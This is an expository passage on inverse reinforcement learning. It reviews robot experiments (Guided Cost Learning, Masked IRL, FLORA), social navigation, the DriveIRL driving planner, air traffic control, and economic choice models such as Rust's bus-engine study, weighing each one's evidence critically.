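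The correction is right on average, but it works only on movements that appear in the samples. If the controller makes the gentle movement once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs will probably not include it, and the estimate of Z will be badly wrong. Older methods drew all their samples from one fixed source and had this problem. In simulated tests, more samples generally didn't help them. Guided Cost Learning improves the source during training.

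1. Start with a controller that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run it on the robot a few times and add the recordings to all the earlier ones.
3. Give every recording an importance weight, using its average probability under all the controllers so far.
4. Adjust the cost, which is a neural network, so that the demonstrations become cheaper and the robot's own movements become more expensive. The movements that the current cost makes look cheap, after weighting, get the largest push.
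5. Improve the controller a little for the new cost, without letting it change too much at once or lose all its variety.
6. Go back to step 2.

Improving the cost function and the controller in turn keeps the number of runs on a physical robot manageable. The process settles when the robot's movements and the demonstrations have similar costs.

In step 4, the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely if nothing in the sample resembled them. This happened often when the researchers used small batches, and they fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the sample. They also tested the method's other details on a toy problem with a known answer. Without importance weights, the method found the right average movement but exaggerated how much the movements varied. When the controller had no incentive to keep its movements varied, the variation disappeared.

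A neural network with thousands of parameters can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways. Finn and colleagues narrowed the choice by favouring costs that change at a steady rate during a movement and that fall as a demonstration proceeds. Like Ng and Russell's tie-breakers, these preferences come from the analyst. They matter in practice, since a simulated arm failed to get a peg into its hole without the steady-rate preference.

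### A plate in a rack and almonds in a cup

The researchers tried the method on two tasks with a PR2, a research robot with seven-jointed arms. The first was to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. They had earlier written a cost function for this task by hand, but it produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked one of the plates. The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another, holding the first cup upright until it reached the target. A person demonstrated the tasks by moving the robot's arm.

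The main text reports 25 to 30 demonstrations for each task, but the more detailed appendix reports 20 for the plate and 30 for the almonds. The success rates in the table measure how often the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot and, for pouring, the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the cup. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples, but doesn't improve the distribution it draws them from.

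| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained along with the cost | New controller trained from the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The simpler cost penalised squared distances computed directly from the robot's measurements, without a neural network. It failed completely at pouring, probably because the right angle for the cup depends on where the cup is. The cup has to stay upright on the way and tilt once it arrives. The neural network could represent this kind of condition. The researchers also tried learning a cost directly from camera pixels, but this failed because there were too many ways to fit the demonstrations.

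The robot needed only about 90 five-second practice runs for the plate, less than eight minutes of movement. But the conditions varied very little. The plate demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot practised at a tenth position within that range. For pouring, the target cup's position varied within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle, and the averages in the table come from two test positions. The paper reports no tests with other plates, cups or racks.

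The last column of the table gives the results of a direct test of transfer to new positions, and they differed greatly between the two tasks. The cost function for the plate transferred perfectly, but it had the advantage that the researchers described the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so the cost function adjusted when the slot moved. In the pouring task, the robot had to locate the cup through its camera, and a new controller trained from the finished cost function got only about five of the 15 almonds into the cup.

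The controller trained along with the cost did much better, with about 13 almonds. The cost was useful while the robot was learning but much less useful as a description of the task. Finn and colleagues conclude that for hard tasks one can keep the controller and discard the cost. This works for pouring almonds, but it gives up the main advantage that people usually claim for inferring a reward.

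### Telling the robot what matters

Collecting more demonstrations to narrow down the reward takes a lot of work, but people can often say what they care about. In the MIT paper *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn such remarks into constraints on the reward.

The driver in the worked example shows why this could help. Her choices between two routes fitted four very different pairs of weights. If she had said "I just don't like the hill", a language model might have marked travel time as irrelevant and set the minute weight to zero. That would have left only one pair, with a hill weight of 1, without the need for a second errand. But that pair would have been wrong, because she did mind about time, and the true weights were 0.5 and 2.

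In the MIT task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model (GPT-4o) marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the researchers disturb the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalise any change in the reward:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

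where λ sets how much the second term counts. The obvious alternative is to delete the irrelevant numbers, but then a mistake by the language model removes information for good. A penalty lets the demonstrations overrule the mistake to some extent. With masks from the language model, deletion did poorly, while the penalty still gave better results than an earlier method that simply feeds the instruction into the reward network.

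People also give incomplete instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", a second model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the arm was avoiding. In a test with just six preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%. The share of relevant numbers that were marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%, although the paper reports that every measure improved.

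The paper reports that Masked IRL does up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The main measure was how often the learned reward ranked the better of two recorded movements higher, where guessing would score 50%, rather than how often the robot did the task properly. The 4.7 figure is a comparison with the earlier method that takes the instruction as an input. A method that deletes the irrelevant numbers needed at most 33% more data than Masked IRL, so most of the saving comes from using a mask at all.

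The people in the main experiments were also simulated. They could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop, which allows 242 different preferences. For a test with a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences the researchers had assigned them. For each learned reward, the robot then chose the highest-scoring movement from a recorded set. Its choices fell short of the best available movement by 44.8% less with Masked IRL than with the earlier method, or 59.4% less when the masks were perfect. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one handover task, with preferences that fit the researchers' own list of features.

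### Rewards from five demonstrations

The pouring cost transferred badly, and one way to improve transfer is to restrict what the reward can depend on. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with FLORA, which learns a reward from five video demonstrations. FLORA tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and describes their positions relative to one another, so the colour of a box or the angle of the camera should make little difference to the reward.

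A language model writes short programs that turn these positions into a score for progress, and a separate search tunes the numbers in the programs. The system uses three of the demonstrations for tuning and holds back two to check whether a program generalises. A good program recognises the stages of the task and gives a score that rises steadily during a demonstration. This is a looser kind of inference than softmax IRL because it doesn't consider what else the demonstrator could have done.

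The score doesn't define success either. A separate detector gives the robot a reward of 1 when it finishes the task and 0 otherwise. FLORA adds to this the change in the progress score at each step:

added reward = γ × (score after the step) − (score before the step)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the robot can't collect extra reward by hovering near the target or going back and forth. The additions therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. FLORA also adds a bonus for milestones, which it builds in the same way, so that a robot that drops an object at the last moment still gets credit for having lifted it.

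Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on a real arm, starting each policy with a few demonstrations. After 20 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. With the success detector alone, it completed neither task after 20 minutes, and after an hour it inserted the peg in only 8 of 20 attempts. Unscrewing a light bulb was much harder, and with FLORA the robot succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour.

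The researchers then reused the box-opening reward in new conditions, giving the robot 30 minutes to practise in each. ReWiND, the comparison method, is a reward model trained on the same kind of demonstrations and a large collection of robot data.

| Change from the original task | Success detector alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
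| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| First new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Second new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

This tests transfer much more broadly than the pouring experiment did, although the new boxes had the same hinge mechanism as the old one. The results also depend on which five demonstrations the system gets. In a simulated lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues measured how well FLORA ranked good and bad attempts, with 1 as a perfect score. When the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range of positions, the score for familiar positions stayed at 0.89, but the score for new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.17. As with the driver's two routes, varied demonstrations mattered more than a good fit to what the system had already seen.

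Another test shows that a good fit to successful attempts can be misleading. The researchers replaced FLORA's programs with a neural network trained on the same tracked points. Across the simulated tasks, the network's score followed the progress of successful attempts slightly better than FLORA's did, but it was worse at ranking failures (0.60 against 0.80). The researchers call the programs decisive for generalisation, which seems too strong, because the gap in ranking shrank to 0.52 against 0.57 when the objects moved.

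FLORA assumes that progress never has to go backwards. If a peg jams, the robot needs to pull it out a little and try another angle, but pulling it out lowers the score. This provably doesn't change the best policy in the long run, but a robot with half an hour to practise may still learn not to back out.

### When a reward is worth inferring

In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) repeat the usual advice to infer a reward when the dynamics or the task may change, but only five of the 31 works they review in depth are about IRL. General-purpose robot policies of 2025, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, learned mainly by behaviour cloning, from far more demonstrations than the handful used in the experiments above.

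A cloned policy trained on many varied demonstrations meets fewer unfamiliar situations in which it could fail. None of the robot studies in this section compared its method with a cloned policy, so they can't show which would do better with the same demonstrations. The closest comparison is FLORA's with the success detector, which measures how much a learned reward adds when a robot already has a few demonstrations and can practise.

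On that evidence, inferring a reward is most worthwhile when demonstrations are scarce and practice is easy and safe. Cloning can only copy the five demonstrations of inserting a peg, and can't measure which new attempts are better. A success detector can, but after an hour of practice with one, the robot succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts. With the learned reward, it succeeded in all 20 after a third of the time. Practice was riskier for the helicopter, since a single bad set of weights could destroy it, and the engineers ended up choosing the weights themselves.

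Xu and colleagues call FLORA's transfer to new boxes "zero-shot", but only the reward transferred without further training. The robot still practised for 30 minutes with each new box. A cloned policy would need no practice if it generalised to the new box. Otherwise it would need new demonstrations, which someone could perhaps record in the same half hour.

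## Driving and walking among other people

When a demonstrator moves among other people, the transition dynamics include their choices, which depend partly on what she does. Unlike a plate that a robot reaches for, a pedestrian may respond by stepping aside, stopping or speeding up. Similarly, a driver who edges towards a gap in traffic may cause the car behind the gap to slow down and widen it.

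The reward also has to cover comfort, distance and right of way. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) points out that the socially acceptable path may take a robot more time and energy, and that anyone who writes this reward by hand has to make unproven assumptions about what counts as social.

An inferred reward can help predict people or control a machine, and the merging car in Arora and Doshi's example could use it for both. The car can model the driver already on the motorway to predict whether she will make room, and it can learn how to merge from people who used the same ramp. Researchers can check predictions against a recording of what everybody did. Control is harder to check because once the car does something the recorded driver didn't do, the recording no longer shows how the others would have responded.

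### Forecasting pedestrians from video

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) used maximum entropy IRL to predict where pedestrians would walk. They had 92 videos of two outdoor scenes, in which people walked up to a car, left a car or passed through. Each state in their model is a small square of ground. An image classifier estimated how likely each square was to be grass, gravel, a car or one of six other things, and each of these nine labels supplied four features (its probability and three measures of distance). Three features for the tracking software and one for travel time brought the total to 40.

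The tracking software can record a person in the wrong square, so Kitani and colleagues treated its readings as extra features, whose weights shrink during training if the readings are unreliable.

In the main forecasting test, each model was given the pedestrian's start and destination and scored by the probability it assigned to the path she took. IRL did better than a model that looks only one step ahead and one that counts which way earlier pedestrians went from each spot. It also learned that people keep to the pavement even when a diagonal across the car park would be quicker.

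This was a test of prediction, and it was easier than what a robot would face because the destination was known. The model also does not account for how other pedestrians move. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) included their movements by using a procedure from game theory in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to how the others have played. It reports more accurate long-term predictions on several datasets of people interacting.

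### Which side to pass on

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each can keep to her right or her left. They pass easily if both make the same choice and block each other otherwise. The reward is 0 for passing on the right, −1 for passing on the left, and −5 for blocking each other. Under softmax choice over the joint outcomes, they pass on the right 72% of the time, pass on the left 27% of the time, and block each other 1% of the time.

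Each person keeps right about 73% of the time. A model that used only this rate, and predicted the two people independently, would predict that they block each other about 40% of the time. A robot relying on it would greatly overestimate how often people in corridors block each other.

*Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) avoided this by using maximum entropy learning on whole paths that arise from people's interactions. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) separated the decision to go left or right from the natural variation in people's exact paths. Without this separation, a model might average the left and right paths and predict that people walk straight into each other.

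A robot can use a joint model for both prediction and control by treating itself as one of the people and following its own part of the predicted movement. But a close match to recorded paths would only show that the model predicts people well. People may not treat a robot as they treat each other, and *Learning Early Social Maneuvers* mentions that people often watch a passing robot with apprehension. A reward inferred from people walking among people may therefore be wrong for the robot, and finding out requires testing the robot in a crowd.

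### Scoring a hundred ways to drive

Researchers have also used IRL to predict how people drive. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) inferred rewards from real traffic, including scenes in which drivers interacted. They report that their method predicted driving better than other IRL methods did. They wanted self-driving cars to use these rewards, but they evaluated only predictions and did not use the rewards to control a car.

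In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) put an inferred reward in a real car. Their planner, DriveIRL, comes from the self-driving company Motional and repeats three steps as it drives.

1. Generate 50 to 150 candidate paths along the planned route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. Check each candidate for safety. Imagine that the car follows it for one second and then brakes firmly, while all the other vehicles brake hard. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres, discard the candidate.
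3. Score the remaining candidates with a neural network and follow the best one.

Only the network that scores the candidates is learned. Its inputs include the time to a possible collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, and how jerky the ride would be. Training uses the softmax formula. Z is a sum over only about a hundred candidates, so it can be computed without the sampling that Guided Cost Learning needed for a robot arm.

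The human driver's exact path is almost never among the candidates, so the researchers treated the nearest candidate as the demonstration. They first removed any candidates that might be unsafe. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in their development tests rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

DriveIRL's demonstrations came from a skilled driver in the centre of Las Vegas and compr
ised 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total. Phan-Minh and colleagues left out scenarios with lane changes because they were mainly interested in following traffic smoothly. This removed many of the situations in which drivers have to negotiate with one another. The engineers also specified how other people would move. DriveIRL predicts other cars with a hand-written formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, and assumes that pedestrians keep walking at the same velocity.

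### A hand-written driver for comparison

The Intelligent Driver Model can also drive a car, by adjusting its speed to the vehicle ahead. The researchers compared it with DriveIRL on 3,000 test scenarios in which the other road users moved exactly as they had in the recording. In the table, higher is better for the first three measures and lower for the last two.

| Planner | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Deviation from the human's path | Collision rate |
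|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 2.4 | 0.003 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 4.0 | 0.161 |

DriveIRL was somewhat safer than the hand-written model and drove much more like the human. The hand-written model gave a more comfortable ride and made at least as much progress. Similarity to human driving is a poor measure of quality on its own, because the constant-speed planner stayed closer to the human's path than the Intelligent Driver Model did but collided about 30 times as often.

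The comparison also can't isolate the benefit of inferring the reward, because the two planners differ in almost everything else. Isolating it would require comparing DriveIRL with a planner that has the same candidates and inputs but hand-tuned weights. The paper doesn't compare DriveIRL with a cloned policy either. The engineers' choice of inputs mattered a great deal. When they removed the time to collision, the collision rate in development tests rose from 0.001 to 0.055.

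Phan-Minh and colleagues call the safety score a lower bound because replayed drivers can't react, as real ones would, when the planner drives more slowly than the human did. But replay can also inflate the score, because a driver who braked to let the human through will brake again whatever the planner does.

### Fifteen miles on the Las Vegas Strip

The researchers then tested DriveIRL on the Strip, a busy road lined with hotels and casinos, with an operator ready to take over. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it.

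This is a real test of control among people who react, and the planner handled heavy traffic and drivers cutting in. But the drive covered only 6.9 miles. Even if the filter made no difference and undesired behaviour continued at two incidents per 8.8 miles, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none over that distance.

DriveIRL learns a single reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this is true of most IRL in real-world settings, and object that other reward functions may explain the same driving equally well. Their method estimates a probability distribution over rewards, so a cautious planner can prefer actions that turn out acceptably under all the plausible ones. Earlier methods of this kind, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, were too slow for large problems. Bajgar and colleagues estimate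 the value of each action first and then work back to the reward:

reward of an action = value of the action − γ × (expected value of the best action afterwards)

The method needs one subtraction per action instead of the solution to a whole planning problem. It has been tested in simulations, including one of motorway driving, but not yet in city traffic like that of Las Vegas.

### Landing at Seattle-Tacoma

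Air traffic controllers also balance efficiency against keeping planes apart. In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tried to infer how controllers do this from three days of landings at Seattle-Tacoma airport in January 2016. The data gave each plane's position about every 30 seconds.

They penalised a landing path for its length and added two other penalties. One depends on the plane's position and heading. The other applies when two planes are too close both horizontally and vertically. Training adjusts the distances that count as too close, starting from a deliberately cautious 7.5 km and 3 km. The system plans the landings in order of arrival and treats every earlier plane as a moving obstacle with a known, fixed path, so later planes have to work around earlier ones.

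With the location penalty, the planner stayed closer to the recorded landings than a planner that only looked for the shortest path. There is much less evidence on spacing, mainly an example with five planes landing at once. Tolstaya and colleagues write that a sixth plane would avoid the heavily penalised regions around the others, "eliminating" the possibility of collisions. A penalty can't guarantee this, because the planner will still route a plane through those regions whenever the alternatives score worse. They do say that the approach still needs checking in a realistic simulator.

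The location penalty also doesn't distinguish dangerous airspace from airspace that is simply unused. Every block starts with a cost of 100, and training changes only the blocks that real or planned flights pass through, so the rest keep that high cost. The researchers suggest that the learned costs could identify unused airspace for other autonomous aircraft, but planes may have avoided it because of high ground or noise restrictions, and three days of landing data aren't enough to determine the reason.

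### What keeps it out of air traffic control

In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Aviation and Future Outlooks*, Nigam, Choi and colleagues (2025) found over 3,000 engineering papers that mention IRL, but only just over 100 in aerospace engineering. These counts aren't adjusted for the size of each field, so they somewhat exaggerate the gap. But the survey's list of 24 aviation papers is generous, because eleven use only methods that imitate experts without recovering a reward. In the air traffic studies on the list, researchers learned from recorded flights and decisions, and none of these studies describes a system that directs live traffic.

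In one study, cloning did better than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) at predicting when officials at Newark and San Francisco would use a ground delay programme, which holds planes at their departure airports because the destination can't take them yet. In another study, which used a simulated drone connected to a mobile phone network, IRL did better when the system had errors or the demonstrations were incomplete.

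Nigam and colleagues attribute the slow progress to several obstacles. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration require extensive evidence of safety, but policies computed from inferred rewards have few theoretical guarantees. Researchers also lack shared benchmarks for comparing methods. Each additional aircraft multiplies the number of possible situations, and an air traffic system has to account for pilots, controllers, ground crews, the weather and how they all affect one another.

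Data on emergencies may be the hardest to get. A controller's or pilot's priorities matter most when an engine fails or a storm closes a runway, but engine failures are rare and detailed records of them can be difficult to obtain. More recordings of ordinary landings would help only a little.

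## Economic choices: engines, cars and paid fiction

Economists were inferring rewards from sequences of decisions more than a decade before machine-learning researchers took up the problem. They call the method dynamic discrete choice. It is "dynamic" because each choice affects later ones, and "discrete" because people choose between separate options, such as keeping an old car or buying a new one. Like IRL, it treats the decision as an MDP and looks for the reward function that best explains the observed choices. Rawat and Rust explain that IRL researchers mostly want a machine that acts well, while economists usually want to predict what people would do if a tax or a price changed.

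### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

An early example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. If Zurcher left an old engine in a bus for too long, it might break down with passengers on board, but if he replaced it too early, he spent thousands of dollars sooner than he needed to.

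Zurcher gave Rust his records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, including monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust fitted his main model to 104 of the buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced the engine in only 60 of those decisions.

The state in Rust's MDP is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. There are two actions. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage goes up by zero, one or two steps by the next month, with probabilities that Rust estimated from the odometer readings. If he replaces it, the count starts again from zero. The reward is minus the cost:

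- keep: −(running cost at the current mileage)
- replace: −(cost of replacement) − (running cost at zero miles)

Running costs include maintenance and whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost the company in lost goodwill. Rust had no data on either, so he inferred their total from Zurcher's decisions.

Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, so Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things that were missing from the records. For example, a driver might have told him that a bus was running smoothly, or every bay in the workshop might have been full.

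Like maximum entropy IRL, Rust's algorithm solves the whole decision problem again for each new guess at the costs. Each guess took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

A softmax choice model determines only the ratios between costs, but Rust also knew the replacement cost in dollars. For the newer buses, he estimated this cost at 11.7 units, and the company's figure was $9,499, so one unit was worth about $810. The last two rows of the table convert his estimates to dollars in this way.

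| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, if Zurcher plans ahead | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| The same, if he considers only the current month | $126 | $70 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, but his published coefficients work out at $3.91.)

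Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles sooner, even though they cost about a quarter more to replace. Rust attributes this to Zurcher expecting their running costs to rise more than twice as fast. This is plausible, but Rust estimated this from the same early replacements it is supposed to explain. An independent check would need the maintenance bills.

### What the engine records left open

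Rust also tested whether Zurcher planned ahead. A model in which Zurcher considered future months fitted his decisions better than one in which he considered only the current month. The p-value was 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 ones, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Ferrall (2023) resolved some discrepancies in how the data had been processed and replicated Rust's estimates and tests in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*

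This result depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust let them vary with mileage in any way, the two models fitted equally well. The better argument against a short-sighted Zurcher is the $126 in the table. It implies that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost over $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, which Rust considers implausible. General knowledge about buses therefore did more than the replacement records to settle the question.

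Rust also couldn't determine the shape of the cost curve from the records, because few engines had gone beyond 300,000 miles. Several curves fitted about equally well but gave very different predictions for the oldest engines. With one curve, the chance of replacement rose sharply after 300,000 miles, and with another it eventually fell. Rust therefore showed Zurcher the predictions and asked which looked most like his own decisions. Zurcher chose the ones in which the chance levels off at 7% or 8% a month. Asking the demonstrator is an easy way to narrow down the candidates, but it works only if he knows his own habits.

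Rust wanted the costs in order to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. Prices had hardly changed during the period, so he could have learned very little by comparing purchases at different prices. His two models predicted the same demand at the actual price of parts but different demand at other prices. The model with a short-sighted Zurcher had him reacting much more strongly to a price change. This is the same problem as with the driver and the roadworks, and Rust had no purchases at other prices to check the predictions against.

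### One formula with two explanations

Like the driver's errands, the hidden influences in Rust's model make sensible choices look random to an outsider. Maximum entropy IRL starts from a different assumption but leads to the same formula.

In Rust's model, let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, leaving out this month's hidden influences. Zurcher adds the hidden influences to the Q of each action and picks the action with the higher total. If the hidden influences are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (the bell-like curve behind the logit model), an outsider sees softmax choice:

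P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all actions in s)

Q also has to include the future. Zurcher knows that next month he will have new information and can again pick the better action, so on average next month is worth more to him than the higher of its two Q values. With Gumbel influences, it is worth the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected value of log(sum of exp(Q) over all actions in the next state)

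Maximum entropy IRL replaces the hidden influences with a monthly bonus equal to the entropy of the chooser's policy, which is larger when her choices are less predictable. Solving for the best policy with this bonus gives exactly the same two equations.

Suppose keeping and replacing an engine are equally good. In Rust's model, choosing after seeing the hidden influences is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more on average than choosing blindly. In maximum entropy IRL, the best policy splits the choices evenly, and the entropy of an even split is also log 2.

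*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result as a theorem. The hidden influences must be independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale one, and the entropy bonus must have weight one. Under these conditions, the same reward function and discount factor give every sequence of states and actions the same probability in both models, so the models cannot be distinguished from observed choices.

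The match is with maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of the method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. Their original 2008 version also counts randomness in the environment as entropy, which Rawat and Rust say makes the model too risk-seeking. The two versions agree on a road map, where the outcome of a turn is certain, but they can differ for buses, whose monthly mileage is partly random.

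Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matejka and McKay, 2015) partly answers this by using entropy to measure the cost of gathering information before a choice. But its model covers a single decision, and extending it to a series would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

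If the bus company wanted to replace Zurcher's judgement with a fixed rule based on mileage, it would matter whether his choices vary because of hidden information or because of mistakes. The rule would ignore information such as broken parts and full workshops, but it would also prevent his mistakes.

Both explanations can also be wrong. Rust's model assumes that the hidden influences are independent from month to month, but a worn part that worries a mechanic in May will probably still worry him in June. Rust tested this assumption by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict the current one after accounting for mileage. For the newer buses it did (p = 0.004), so the assumption failed, and he suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the reason. For the 1975 buses he found no strong evidence against the assumption.

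### Car taxes that Denmark hasn't tried

Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because these taxes have changed little, past data can't show directly what would happen if the government cut them. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) inferred people's preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing taxes, then computed how those people would behave under other tax rates. Rawat and Rust use the study, which Rust co-wrote, to show why economists infer preferences.

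This is harder than predicting one person's choices. If new cars became cheaper, second-hand prices would probably fall too, which would change the choices of people who never buy a new car. The researchers therefore calculated a new market equilibrium for each set of taxes. The route-choice models lacked this step, so they couldn't predict traffic after a bridge closed.

Gillingham and colleagues found that if Denmark lowered its tax on new cars and raised its tax on fuel, most citizens would be better off, total revenue from car taxes would rise, and carbon dioxide emissions from cars would fall. This result is computed from a model, so it depends on preferences estimated from people who had only ever faced high taxes, and on the market adjusting as the model assumes. Still, simulating different taxes is much easier than introducing each one, and it can at least help a government decide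 which to try first.

### Charging for the next episode

Some websites publish novels in short episodes. A reader can pay to unlock the next one at once, wait until it becomes free, or stop reading. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, inferred readers' rewards from 15 months of reading and payment records from one such platform. The state included the text of the episodes, which a neural network converted into numbers.

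They used adversarial IRL, the method that Zhao and Liang applied to Shanghai taxis. It learns directly from the recorded sequences, so the researchers didn't need a separate model of how one episode leads to the next. That helps because it would be very hard to write down what a reader expects from an episode she hasn't read. But as Rawat and Rust point out, methods like this still assume that people's expectations are accurate on average. If readers are regularly too optimistic about the next episode, the inferred rewards will be wrong.

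A reader who pays for an episode may want that episode, or she may only want to get to the next one. The original form of adversarial IRL can provably separate these motives only if outcomes are certain and the reward doesn't depend on the action. Neither condition holds here, since paying for an episode is different from waiting for it. Lee and colleagues separated the motives by assuming that giving up has a reward of zero and leads to nothing further. This normalization gives a fixed point for working out the other rewards.

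In the model, two main groups of readers, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. The researchers used the inferred rewards to compare pricing policies. Readers who are willing to pay a lot may still abandon a story during a weak stretch, so giving them free access to the weaker episodes can increase what they buy later. The best policies therefore put paywalls at the most gripping episodes and left weaker ones free. Longer delays could also shift reading towards paid episodes.

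In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir studied a platform that actually cut its waiting times, across 10,000 series with over a million users. People read more after the cuts. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading because fewer people saw a reason to pay. This fits the prediction that waiting pushes some readers to pay. In certain series, though, even drastic cuts led loyal readers to pay more. The effect seems to depend on how strongly each episode makes people want the next one, so a single rule about delays is unlikely to suit every story.

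### What tennis players believe about their serves

The economic studies so far treat the reward as unknown and assume that people know the transition dynamics. Rust, for example, assumed that Zurcher knew how quickly buses gather miles. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), which Rust also co-wrote, instead takes the reward as known and infers what professional players believed.

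Rawat and Rust describe the state as the score within a game and the action as the direction of the serve. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Because the reward is fixed, the researchers could infer from her choices how she thinks each direction affects her chance of winning. They also had to restrict the form of these beliefs, since a separate belief for every score and direction would leave too many unknowns.

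They found that professionals do not serve optimally, and attribute this to mistaken beliefs about which serves work. A standard IRL method applied to the same matches would assume that the players' beliefs were correct. If a player served wide too often because she overestimated her wide serve, the method would infer that she liked serving wide for its own sake.

The same confusion could affect the bus study. If Zurcher overestimated how often old engines fail, Rust's model would show this as a high running cost. Rust is careful to call his estimates Zurcher's perceptions of cost.

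Tennis suits this approach because the rules define what winning a game means. But a player may have other aims, such as saving energy or trying out a serve to use later in the match, and the method would wrongly attribute the resulting choices to beliefs about the current game. Few decisions outside sport have a reward this clear. Rawat and Rust add that there has been little work on inferring rewards from the behaviour of people with limited ability to optimise, or on telling that limitation apart from false beliefs.

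### Predicting a policy before it starts

A close fit to existing data is weak evidence for any of these models, because researchers often revise a model until it fits. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, call this "pre-testing". A better test is to predict behaviour in data the researchers didn't use, preferably data from after something important has changed. Economists have done more of this than IRL researchers, and it is probably the most useful practice IRL researchers can borrow from them.

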